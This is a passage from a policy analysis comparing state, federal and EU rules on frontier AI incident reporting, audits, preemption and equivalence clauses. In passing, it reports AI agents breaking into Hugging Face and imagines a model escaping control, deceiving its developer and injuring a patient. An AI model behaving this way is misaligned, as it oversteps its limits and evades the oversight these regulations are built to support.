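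That was a fair judgement of two states. Illinois has since added the yearly audit, which a developer cannot satisfy by reusing a document it has already written. The wording also differs in smaller ways that a single text has to allow for:

- **Format.** Illinois requires the risk summaries in a large developer's transparency report to be machine-readable. New York has no such rule.
- **Deployment.** Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), giving a model to an outside party mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deploying it. Illinois adds research to that list. If a developer gives a new model to a university lab for research that is not an evaluation, it may owe a transparency report in New York and none in Illinois.
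- **Who counts as a developer.** New York expressly covers someone who has started training a model and intends to pass 10^26 operations. Illinois's definition doesn't mention intention, so a developer partway through its first large training run could argue that it is not yet covered there.
- **Universities.** The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* exempts accredited New York universities doing academic research, and the state's Empire AI consortium. SB 315 contains no similar exemption.
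- **Disclosure statements.** Large developers must renew these every year in Illinois and every two years in New York.

A developer can handle most of these differences by following the stricter version everywhere, which means publishing a detailed, machine-readable report before any outside release and renewing both statements yearly. This is a very small burden for a company like OpenAI, but it may matter more as the laws reach smaller companies. Crowell & Moring cites projections of about 30 models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, and the laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states.

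Following the strictest version also doesn't protect a developer from disagreement between regulators. If California's Attorney General accepts a framework, New York's can still sue because the framework lacks the detail that New York's law requires. Only a clause recognising compliance with another state's law could prevent this, and no state has written one.

### Sharing reports through a financial-regulation platform

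The states could also share the reports they receive. Narayan (2026) proposed using an existing platform for financial regulation as a secure channel for confidential safety reports, in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, published by the legal site Lawfare on 24 September. New York is a natural place to start because it put its AI office inside a financial regulator. Narayan starts with the danger posed by models that developers use internally before release, citing the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, most of which ran on an unreleased research model.

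New York's statute lets DIGIT send incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities", a phrase broad enough to include the offices in California and Illinois, as well as states with no frontier AI law. The breadth looks deliberate, because the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* lists wider access to incident reports among the protections that go beyond California's law.

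The platform would spare the states from building a new channel. It could also fill the gap in California's federal clause, because DIGIT could pass its copies of federal reports to Cal OES.

Sharing reports between states would not replace any of the four filings in the example. California requires the developer to report to Cal OES, and even a complete report forwarded by New York does not satisfy that duty. The developer would also still have to undergo the Illinois audit and publish a framework. Regulators would benefit because they would learn about incidents sooner and could compare what a developer had told each of them. Developers would benefit only if the states later changed their laws to accept a shared report in place of a direct filing.

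Sharing might also run mostly in one direction, from New York to California and Illinois. Illinois copied California's list of permitted recipients, and the only entry that could cover another state's office is "appropriate State agencies". SB 315 capitalizes "State", which suggests it means Illinois's own agencies, and California's phrase probably refers to California's own agencies too. Both laws also require officials to "strongly consider" the risks of sharing, while New York leaves that to DIGIT's discretion.

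Confidentiality is the harder problem, because New York exempts the reports it shares from its own freedom of information law but cannot exempt them from other jurisdictions' laws. Illinois protects any incident report submitted to its agency or Attorney General, which arguably includes one sent by New York. The California Legislature's text exempts reports submitted to Cal OES "pursuant to this section", which may not include a report that DIGIT forwards under New York law. Other exemptions in California's public records law might apply, but DIGIT would want to confirm that before sending Cal OES a sensitive report, such as one describing how a model escaped.

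## Is there a federal standard that the states could designate?

In December 2026, no federal standard met California's conditions. The federal measures aimed at frontier AI were voluntary, and none set a rule for reporting AI incidents. Several bills would create such a rule. The most developed, the FRONTIER Act, would probably meet California's substantive conditions. But as introduced, it would displace the state duty that Cal OES might otherwise let developers meet by complying with the Act.

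### Federal measures already in place

A federal law, regulation or guidance document qualifies for designation only if it is aimed at catastrophic risk and its reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. Most federal measures don't meet the reporting condition.

CAISI's testing agreements arguably have the right purpose, because the testers look for dangerous capabilities. But testing a model is different from reporting incidents to the government. An agreement with one company is also hard to call a law, a regulation or guidance, although OpenAI proposed in 2025 that such agreements count as compliance.

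President Trump's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, does not provide a standard that the states could designate, for a similar reason. It set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and these reviews are not incident reports. An agency could still publish a reporting guideline as part of its work under the order, and Cal OES could then consider that guideline.

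On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes a voluntary pledge on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these requires companies to report incidents to the government. Illinois requires a match on incident reporting as well as audits, so the external auditor alone would not meet its conditions.

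The closest binding federal law is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). Once its implementing rule is in force, companies in critical infrastructure must report major cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. That deadline is much shorter than the 15 days allowed by California's SB 53. A theft of model weights might be reportable if the developer were a covered company. But CIRCIA would not cover a model that deceived its developer without causing a cyber incident, so it is weaker than SB 53 on scope. Its purpose doesn't match either, because Congress wrote it for cyberattacks in general and not for catastrophic risk from AI. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, noted in 2026 that four years after Congress passed CIRCIA, there was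 still no settled definition of the incidents that companies must report.

CIRCIA is more useful as a model because it has its own recognition clause. A company does not have to report to CISA if it must already give another federal agency substantially similar information within a substantially similar time. The exception applies only once CISA and the other agency have an agreement and a way to share reports, so CISA still learns about the incident. California's clause, by contrast, lets a developer switch to the federal route even if there is no arrangement for sharing reports.

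CIRCIA's test is also easier to apply because it has separate requirements for information and timing. A very short deadline therefore cannot make up for a thin report, whereas SB 53 leaves Cal OES to decide whether it can. However, a developer could not use CIRCIA's exception to replace a CISA report with one to Cal OES, because only reports to other federal agencies count.

### The bills in Congress

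In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists transparency, reporting of critical safety incidents, whistleblower protection, and outside verification as the draft's main requirements for frontier developers. The draft would also have preempted state laws on AI development for three years.

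Commentators disagreed about the extent of that preemption. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override laws such as Illinois's SB 315, but quoted a critic who said it replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling". The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Cal OES could not have designated a discussion draft in any case. In July, the sponsors put its frontier provisions in a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

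Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems. The table compares the two bills and the changes to the FRONTIER Act that Trahan proposed in November.

| Proposal | What developers would report | Deadline and recipient | Effect on state law | Status in December 2026 |
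|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), as introduced | Theft of or tampering with weights, loss of control, certain deception by a model, harm from a catastrophic risk | 72 hours, to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; 24 hours, to law enforcement, if the danger is imminent | Displaces state rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, with no end date | In House committees |
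| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's revision | A wider range of safety incidents | Full text not released | Displaces only weaker state rules | Outline published; Obernolte had not agreed to it |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Incidents outside testing that involve systems offered to others | 15 days, to the Department of Homeland Security | No preemption reported | In the House Homeland Security Committee |

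The FRONTIER Act would meet both of California's tests fairly easily. Its definition of catastrophic risk closely follows SB 53's, and its 72-hour deadline is stricter than California's. Like California, it requires incident reports from every developer above 10^26 operations, regardless of revenue. It also covers more incidents than the state laws, including thefts of weights and losses of control that hurt nobody.

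New York's test should not be a problem either, because the bill uses the same 72-hour period and starts it at the same point.

The Illinois clause would be harder to satisfy. The bill's yearly audit copies much of SB 315, including its rules on the auditor's independence, but the federal auditor would check only whether a developer had followed its own safety framework. That is narrower than the Illinois audit and leaves out incident reporting, which the Illinois clause requires a federal audit to cover.

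The audits would apply to different companies too. A developer would need the federal audit if, over the previous 36 months, it had revenue above $50 million and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A company with yearly revenue of $600 million that had spent $800 million on AI development over that period would need an audit in Illinois but not under the federal bill. The federal bill would require much more than Illinois does of the very largest developers, because a licensed outside body would have to assess whether their safeguards were adequate and report at least every six months. The Illinois agency would have to decide whether this extra scrutiny of a few companies made up for the gaps elsewhere.

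The AI Kill Switch Act matches California's 15-day deadline but would probably be too narrow to qualify. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train. A system offered to others must also have earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Incidents during structured testing do not count. The July attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test with an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it. SB 53's incident rules have no revenue test and can apply to models that a developer uses only internally. Cal OES could reasonably decline to treat the two as equivalent, and New York would almost certainly find 15 days too slow.

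Moran has also proposed the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). It would cover near misses, in which serious harm was reasonably likely and only luck or another factor unrelated to the developer's safeguards prevented it. If a model gave a user dangerous help with a weapon but the user lacked the skill to finish it, the developer might have to report the incident. The state laws have no general duty to report near misses.

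H.R. 9477 aims to address serious harm to national security or public safety, which overlaps with catastrophic risk but isn't identical to it. Cal OES would have to decide whether the two purposes were close enough. California would accept any deadline up to 15 days, while New York would expect one near 72 hours. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June with one sponsor.

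Few of these bills had moved far. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists only the bill's introduction on 23 July and its referral to two committees. Any bill that Congress has not passed lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

### If Congress displaces the state rules

A recognition clause has an effect only while the state duty it covers is in force. If Congress displaces California's duty to report incidents, a developer has no reason to ask for deemed compliance with it, and Cal OES has no reason to designate a federal standard. The same is true in New York. Illinois's clause covers the whole Act, so it could still matter for any duties that Congress left in place.

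Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would have this effect on all three states. It forbids them to adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. A state could argue that duties already in force when the bill passed were not "new". The sponsors clearly meant to include those duties, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. But a court would start with the words of the statute and might give the summary little weight.

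The change from state to federal rules could leave a gap. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group's president, Brad Carson, objected that preemption would start at once although the market for outside verification would take years to develop. Incident reporting has a shorter version of the same problem. Suppose the bill became law on 1 March 2027:

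- On 1 March, the states could no longer enforce their incident-reporting rules.
- By 28 August, 180 days later, the Under Secretary would have to open a federal reporting channel.
- By 1 March 2028, large developers would have to publish their safety frameworks and arrange their first audits.

If a model escaped control and injured a patient in April 2027, the developer might have no one to send a written report to, because the 72-hour duty depends on a federal channel that need not exist by then. Only the 24-hour notice to law enforcement would clearly apply, and only if there were still an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Equivalence avoids this problem, because the state duty continues until a state agency has designated a federal standard and the developer has chosen to follow it. Congress could also avoid it by delaying preemption until the federal channel opens.

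But the FRONTIER Act would give California more information than the state's own recognition clause does. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the incident reports that developers send to the Under Secretary. They could also sue developers under the federal law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues.

California's whistleblower protections would probably survive too, because section 9 concerns what developers disclose, how others audit them and what they report to governments. They would then matter more, since Americans for Responsible Innovation found no channel in the bill for whistleblowers to report violations.

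Trahan's revision would displace less state law. Her outline of 19 November proposes "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws more protective than the federal bill and override weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The recognition clauses would then be useful only where a state's rule was stricter than the federal one, but not much stricter. California's present 15-day rule would presumably disappear because it is weaker than a 72-hour federal rule. If California first adopted the 48-hour deadline in Newsom's November plan, its rule might survive, and Cal OES could then consider designating the federal one.

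It might also be hard to tell which rule was stricter. A 48-hour California rule that still excluded thefts of model weights that caused no harm would set a shorter deadline than the FRONTIER Act but cover fewer incidents. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide whether such a law was more protective. Unless Congress gave that decision to an agency, it would probably fall to a court, which could compare the laws as a whole or duty by duty.

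### If Congress leaves the state rules in place

The recognition clauses matter most if Congress creates a federal reporting duty without preempting the state ones. They would then determine whether a developer has to meet both the federal and state duties or can choose to meet only the federal one. For a single incident, a developer could have to file five written reports if both apply, but only two if it can choose the federal duty.

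Congress might also pass a statute that doesn't mention state law, leaving the courts to decide whether it implicitly preempts the state rules. In that case, Morrison Foerster expects the recognition clauses to act as a safety valve. The firm adds that the clauses may influence Congress when it considers an express preemption clause.

The legal argument is stronger for some kinds of implied preemption than for others. Courts can find that state law conflicts with federal law because nobody can obey both, but that would rarely be true of incident reporting rules. A developer facing a 72-hour federal deadline and a 15-day state one can meet both by reporting to each government on day 2, so the recognition clause would rarely be needed to prevent this kind of conflict.

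A court can also find a conflict when state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. The designation clauses help most with this kind of conflict. Suppose Congress wanted developers to report frankly through one confidential federal channel, and a court worried that sending copies to several state offices would discourage them. Designation in California would remove the separate state report, but until Cal OES acted, the duplicate duty would remain and Cal OES would have the power to keep it. The same is true of New York. Illinois is in a stronger position because designation there is mandatory.

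The clauses help little if a court decides that federal regulation leaves no room for state rules on the subject, and they might even hurt. All three laws treat a developer's failure to meet its chosen federal standard as a state violation, so a state would be punishing breaches of federal rules. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a state crime of failing to carry federal immigration registration papers, because Congress had left states no room to add penalties. Immigration is a much more federal subject than AI safety, and a developer chooses the federal route under these clauses, but a developer facing a state fine for a late federal report could still cite the case.

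No court has ruled on any of this for frontier AI laws. The Federal Trade Commission has come closest to forcing a decision on AI laws in general. In July 2026 it sought comment on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Colorado had already replaced its law in May, before any court ruled on challenges from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

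The evidence on the political half of Morrison Foerster's argument is better, but discouraging. When the FRONTIER Act's sponsors wrote their bill, California and New York already had recognition clauses and Illinois had just enacted one. The sponsors still named all three states' laws for preemption. Trahan has since moved towards a federal floor, but neither Broadband Breakfast's nor Politico's reporting on her revision connects the change to the clauses.

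### What the companies and their critics want from Congress

OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes a federal framework based on the consensus emerging from the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The Institute for Security and Technology calls this plan "reverse federalism", in which the states agree on an approach, Congress writes it into federal law, and the federal law preempts the state laws. OpenAI's call in August 2026 to strengthen California's SB 53 is consistent with the plan, because a stronger state law would give Congress a stronger text to copy. Recognition clauses would be temporary at most under such a plan.

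OpenAI's plan would have CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release, but the Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are no agreed methods for measuring several of the risks. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if the evaluation missed its deadline. The institute worries most that Congress would enact preemption first, because it is easy to write, and leave the country without working state laws or a working federal system.

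Anthropic also prefers a federal law, but a stronger one. Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, it published its own framework, which would model AI testing on the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of aircraft. The government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests. Even with strict testing, the law would fail Cal OES's first condition, as CAISI's agreements do, if it didn't also require incident reports.

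Americans for Responsible Innovation object to the idea of using SB 53 as the national standard at all. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, Americans for Responsible Innovation call it a good first step on transparency but find four things missing:

- **Verification.** The state has no systematic way to check that a developer keeps its commitments, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.
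- **Standards.** A developer could publish a framework that promises almost nothing.
- **Updating.** California's legislature can amend the law fairly easily, but Congress may take years to do the same.
- **Emergency powers.** A developer that finds a catastrophic risk in a deployed model does not have to reduce it.

These are strong objections to copying SB 53 into federal law, but they are weaker against the narrower use of equivalence. Cal OES has to compare only the reporting standards, and California would keep the rest of SB 53 whatever Congress did about reporting. The group's comparison with New York is also out of date. The group praised an earlier version of the RAISE Act that required reasonable safeguards and barred the release of unreasonably dangerous models, but the final amendments brought that law close to California's.

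The FRONTIER Act addresses much of this criticism. It includes audits, minimum requirements for safety frameworks and emergency orders that can suspend a model. It is less flexible than Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted, because the Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could extend the law to them. The group also criticised the Act for setting no end date for preemption and for letting developers themselves weigh a risky model's benefits against its dangers before release.

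Supporters of a single national rule put more weight on consistency. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, presents the bill as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork". The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about AI adoption and productivity. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, so it gives very little indication of the cost of sending one incident report to several offices.

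At a Washington conference on 1 December, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said that preemption was not a goal in itself and that what mattered was whether companies had a harmonised national approach. Recognition clauses could provide some of that harmonisation for incident reports. Alan Butler of EPIC wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and let ordinary conflict preemption resolve direct disagreements (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Recognition clauses would be most useful under Butler's approach, because the state laws would mostly remain.

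The next Congress looks more favourable to the states. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports new Democratic majorities of at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. It also cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure, also with a federal floor. President Trump could veto either bill, and the Democrats alone would lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override him.

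## What counts as compliance in the EU, and can work done for another regime be used there?

Unlike the three state laws, the EU's AI Act has no clause for general-purpose models that sets out which outside rules can count. A developer that has complied with SB 53 gets no automatic credit in the EU, and no provision lets the AI Office declare SB 53 equivalent for all developers. But the Act leaves providers some freedom in how they prove compliance, and a developer can offer work it did under a foreign law as part of that proof.

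### What signing the Code of Practice does

Article 53 of the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to prepare technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 also requires model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity.

Both articles contain almost the same paragraph on how to prove compliance, as the European Commission's *Article 53* and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) show. A provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. A provider that follows such a standard is presumed to conform. A provider that uses neither must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

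Signatories get less from the Code than they would from a harmonised standard. According to recital 41 of the regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and do not grant a presumption of conformity (Council of the European Union, 2026).

Suppose the AI Office suspects that a developer's adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, was too shallow. If the developer had followed a harmonised standard on testing, the office would have to assume that the testing was sufficient unless it found evidence to the contrary. If the developer had followed the Code, it could present this as evidence, probably good evidence, but the office could weigh it against everything else it knew. Signing the Code would prove very little by itself, because the developer has to show that it did what the Code requires.

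The difference may be small in practice. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the Commission's draft and final guidelines, enforcement against companies that sign up to the Code will focus on whether they follow it. Bertuzzi reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. But the Commission can change its guidelines, and they would not bind a court deciding whether a provider had met Article 55.

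Article 56 sets out how a code gets this standing. The AI Office helps organise the drafting. The Commission then assesses whether the code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, taking account of the opinion of the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission gave the current Code a favourable opinion on 1 August 2025, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*.

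Until July 2026, the Commission could also approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity" across the EU. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, removed that power. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the regulation took effect on 27 July.

The drafters left a loose end. Articles 53 and 55 still refer to providers that do not adhere to an "approved" code, although the Commission can no longer approve one in the old sense. Recital 41 suggests the answer, which is that providers may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. (The recital cites Article 54(2) for this, but that paragraph concerns providers' representatives in the EU, so the drafters evidently meant Article 55(2).)

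A second uncertainty is whether a harmonised standard would replace the whole Code or only part of it. Providers may rely on the Code "until" the EU publishes a standard. Read literally, that means that if the first standard covered only model evaluation, a signatory could in theory lose the Code as proof of its cybersecurity too. That would be odd, and it fits poorly with Article 56(8), which requires the AI Office to encourage the adaptation of codes to emerging standards. The sensible reading is that a standard replaces the Code only for the duties it covers. No harmonised standard for general-purpose models seems to have appeared by December 2026, so nobody has had to settle the question.

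### Who has signed

The European Commission's first list of signatories, published on 1 August 2025, had 26 companies, according to Euronews (2025). A later version had 28. By September 2026, the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Eight companies from the 28-name version were no longer listed, none of them known for frontier models, and one, AI Studio Delta, was new. The Commission updates the list continuously, so it may have changed again by December.

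xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. It can use the Code to show that it meets Article 55, but it has to prove compliance with the transparency and copyright duties in some other way. Meta refused to sign at all, on the grounds that the Code restricts innovation. It still has to comply with the Act. The large Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either.

The Code is separate from a newer one on marking AI-generated content, which more than 180 organisations had signed by August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Signing the newer code does not help a developer prove that it has assessed a frontier model's risks.

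The general-purpose Code does not appear to have changed since its publication. In September 2026 the European Commission still offered the July 2025 chapters and mentioned no revision. A taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, works on applying the Code consistently, and it could change what the Code means in practice without changing the text.

### Proving compliance without the Code

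A provider doesn't need a reason to avoid the Code. Recital 117 of the Act, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 117 Implementation of harmonised codes of practice by the EU Commission*, allows providers to show compliance by other means if no code or standard is available or if they choose not to use one. Meta must use other means, and xAI must do so for two of the Code's three chapters.

The Act does not define "adequate". It must mean adequate to meet the duties in Articles 53 and 55, because the provider has to prove that it complies with those duties. The Code is voluntary, so it cannot be the legal minimum, and the AI Office could not reject a provider's safety measures merely because they differed from the Code's.

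The Code is still the obvious point of comparison for a provider that has not signed it. The provider can carry out a gap analysis, comparing its own measures with the Code's one by one and explaining each difference. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) seem to offer this as an example, not a requirement. Non-signatories can also expect more questions from the AI Office, which would know less about how they work.

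The comparison gives some support to the US government's complaint, reported by Bertuzzi, that the Commission was forcing American companies to sign the Code. The choice isn't entirely free if a company that refuses has to measure itself against the Code anyway and then answer more questions. But a non-signatory can defend a different method, an option a signatory gives up by committing to the Code's. A non-signatory would also have to meet the Act's duties even if there were no Code.

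A non-signatory may remain uncertain for a long time about whether the Commission accepts its means of compliance. Articles 53 and 55 set no deadline for the Commission's assessment and do not require it to issue a formal acceptance. The Commission has also had its enforcement powers for only a few months, so there is very little past practice to guide providers.

### A California framework at the AI Office

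Suppose a large frontier developer that has not signed the Code releases a new model in the United States and Europe in March 2027. The model took more than 10^26 operations to train, so it is above both the American and the European thresholds. The developer sends the AI Office its frontier AI framework and the model's transparency report, both of which it published under SB 53. The table compares them with what the AI Act requires.

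| AI Act duty | What the California documents offer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model and document adversarial testing (Article 55) | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | Test protocols and full records |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level (Article 55) | Risk thresholds, mitigations and the process for reviewing them | Risks outside California's definition, such as large-scale manipulation |
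| Report serious incidents (Article 55) | A description of how the developer identifies and handles critical safety incidents | A procedure for reporting to the AI Office, covering the EU's wider range of incidents |
| Protect the model and its physical infrastructure (Article 55) | Practices for securing unreleased model weights | Security after release, and of the infrastructure |
| Keep technical documentation (Article 53) | Basic facts such as languages and intended uses | Details of training and testing |
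| Inform companies that build on the model (Article 53) | Intended uses and restrictions | Enough detail for those companies to meet their own duties |
| Adopt a copyright policy and summarise training content (Article 53) | Nothing | Both documents |
| Appoint a representative in the EU (Article 54) | Nothing | A written mandate |

The developer can supply the copyright policy, the training summary and the mandate without redoing any of its safety work. The representative must verify that the developer has drawn up the technical documentation and met its obligations, and must keep the documentation available for ten years. If the representative has reason to think that the developer is breaking the rules, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why. A representative hired by the developer may therefore be the first person in Europe to judge whether the California documents are good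 enough.

The safety evidence is harder to supply, partly because the developer wrote both documents for the public, and SB 53 lets it remove trade secrets and details that could endanger security. The AI Office could read the redacted versions online without a submission. It would learn much more from the unredacted framework, the test protocols and the full results, all of which the Act's confidentiality rules would cover. The underlying work would therefore count for more in Europe than the documents published under SB 53.

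Americans for Responsible Innovation worried about a weak framework that satisfies SB 53 while promising almost nothing. Such a framework would fail in the EU, where Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks and protect the model adequately. The AI Office therefore has good reason not to treat compliance with SB 53 as sufficient in general. It would have to read each framework, and a strict one that the developer followed could be strong evidence of compliance with Article 55.

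Incident reporting shows how a gap analysis would work. The developer's procedure uses California's 15-day deadline, but the Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting a theft of model weights. The developer has not signed the Code, so the five-day deadline does not bind it, but Article 55 requires it to report "without undue delay". If it reported a theft to the AI Office on day 12, it would have to explain why it needed a week longer than the Code gives its competitors. The simplest solution is to adopt the shorter deadline for Europe.

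A developer might also have to decide whether an incident is reportable. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* notes that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open, which gives providers some leeway. Two signatories following the same text could therefore report different incidents, which makes a gap analysis less exact. Even with that leeway, a developer that used California's definition would risk non-compliance in the EU by not reporting thefts that hurt nobody.

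The framework would have nothing on large-scale manipulation to compare in the gap analysis, so the developer would have to assess that risk from scratch or show that its model does not pose it.

Providers have extra time, until 2 August 2027, to bring models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to Orrick. They do not have to retrain such a model if that isn't feasible, but they must disclose and justify any missing information. A California transparency report on a later version of the model might help fill some of those gaps.

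### Outside evaluators and international approaches

External testing should carry over better than most of this work. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, signatories should have qualified, independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, with some exceptions, such as when a provider has searched for a suitable evaluator and failed to find one. On outside testing, SB 53 requires a large developer only to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk and how far they were involved with a particular model.

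The Code does not appear to require a European evaluator. If an American laboratory tested whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the developer could describe the test in its California report and give the full results to the AI Office. The office would look at the evaluator's qualifications and independence and the quality of the test. It might find the test inadequate even if disclosing it was enough to satisfy California.

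It is less clear whether tests by CAISI would count in the EU. CAISI is independent of the developers, and its testers may well have access to expertise that private evaluators lack. But it is part of the US government and tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, and some of its findings on weapons or cyberattacks may be too sensitive for a developer to pass to a foreign regulator. A developer that wanted to use a CAISI test in the EU would need to settle in its agreement beforehand which findings it could share.

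Article 56(1) of the Act also requires the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when it encourages and facilitates codes of practice. This requirement influences what goes into a code, but it does not make compliance with a foreign approach count in the EU. It may have contributed to the overlap that CSIS found between the Code and the American laws. The more a code resembles foreign rules, the shorter a foreign developer's gap analysis will be.

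### Recognising foreign assessors

The Act contains one mechanism for recognising work done abroad. The European Commission's *Article 39* covers conformity assessment bodies, which check whether products meet legal requirements. A body from a non-EU country may do the work of an EU "notified body" if the EU has an agreement with that country and the body either meets the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensures "an equivalent level of compliance".

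Under Article 39, an American laboratory that tests facial recognition systems could assess a high-risk system for sale in Europe if an agreement were in place and the EU authorised the laboratory. It would test the system against the AI Act, not American law, so Article 39 would not help a developer whose only argument was that it had complied with SB 53.

Article 39 would not help with a frontier model in any case, because it is in the chapter on high-risk AI systems, some of which need a notified body's approval before they go on sale. General-purpose models do not go through that procedure, so a foreign notified body would have nothing to certify. Providers of these models answer to the AI Office under Articles 53 and 55, which contain no equivalent of Article 39.

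There is one narrow exception in practice. The July amendments put the AI Office in charge of certain high-risk systems built by the same company that developed the underlying model. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the Commission must give the work to notified bodies designated under the Act. A foreign body authorised through Article 39 might qualify. Even then, it would assess only the system, such as a biometric product, and the provider would still have to meet its duties for the model.

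The amendments also let compliance with one EU law count under another. A high-risk system that meets certain conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act now counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. This is deemed compliance, much as in the American states. Another new provision allows limits on some of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk products where EU product law gives "an equivalent or higher level of protection", as long as the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the details.

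That second test is stricter than California's, which has no separate check on overall protection. The European test would exclude a rule that was better on one point and worse on another if it left people less safe overall. But both European provisions recognise only other EU laws, and only for high-risk systems.

The EU can also give a document weight without treating it as proof. When a company tests a system in a regulatory sandbox, a controlled trial under an authority's supervision, the authority writes an exit report. Under Article 57, market surveillance authorities and notified bodies must take that report "positively into account". The Act has no similar provision for safety reports written for trusted foreign regulators. Adding one would be a modest change and would leave the AI Office free to disagree with those reports.

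### What a trade agreement could add

Article 39 depends on agreements with other countries but does not name any. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39* pairs it with Recital 127, which links the policy to the EU's commitments under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade. Those commitments favour mutual recognition of conformity assessment results, wherever the body that produced them is based.

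The EU and the United States have had a mutual recognition agreement since 1998, covering goods such as telecommunications equipment and recreational boats. An American laboratory that can test radio equipment for the European market under this agreement cannot use it to assess AI systems. The two sides would have to agree on AI separately.

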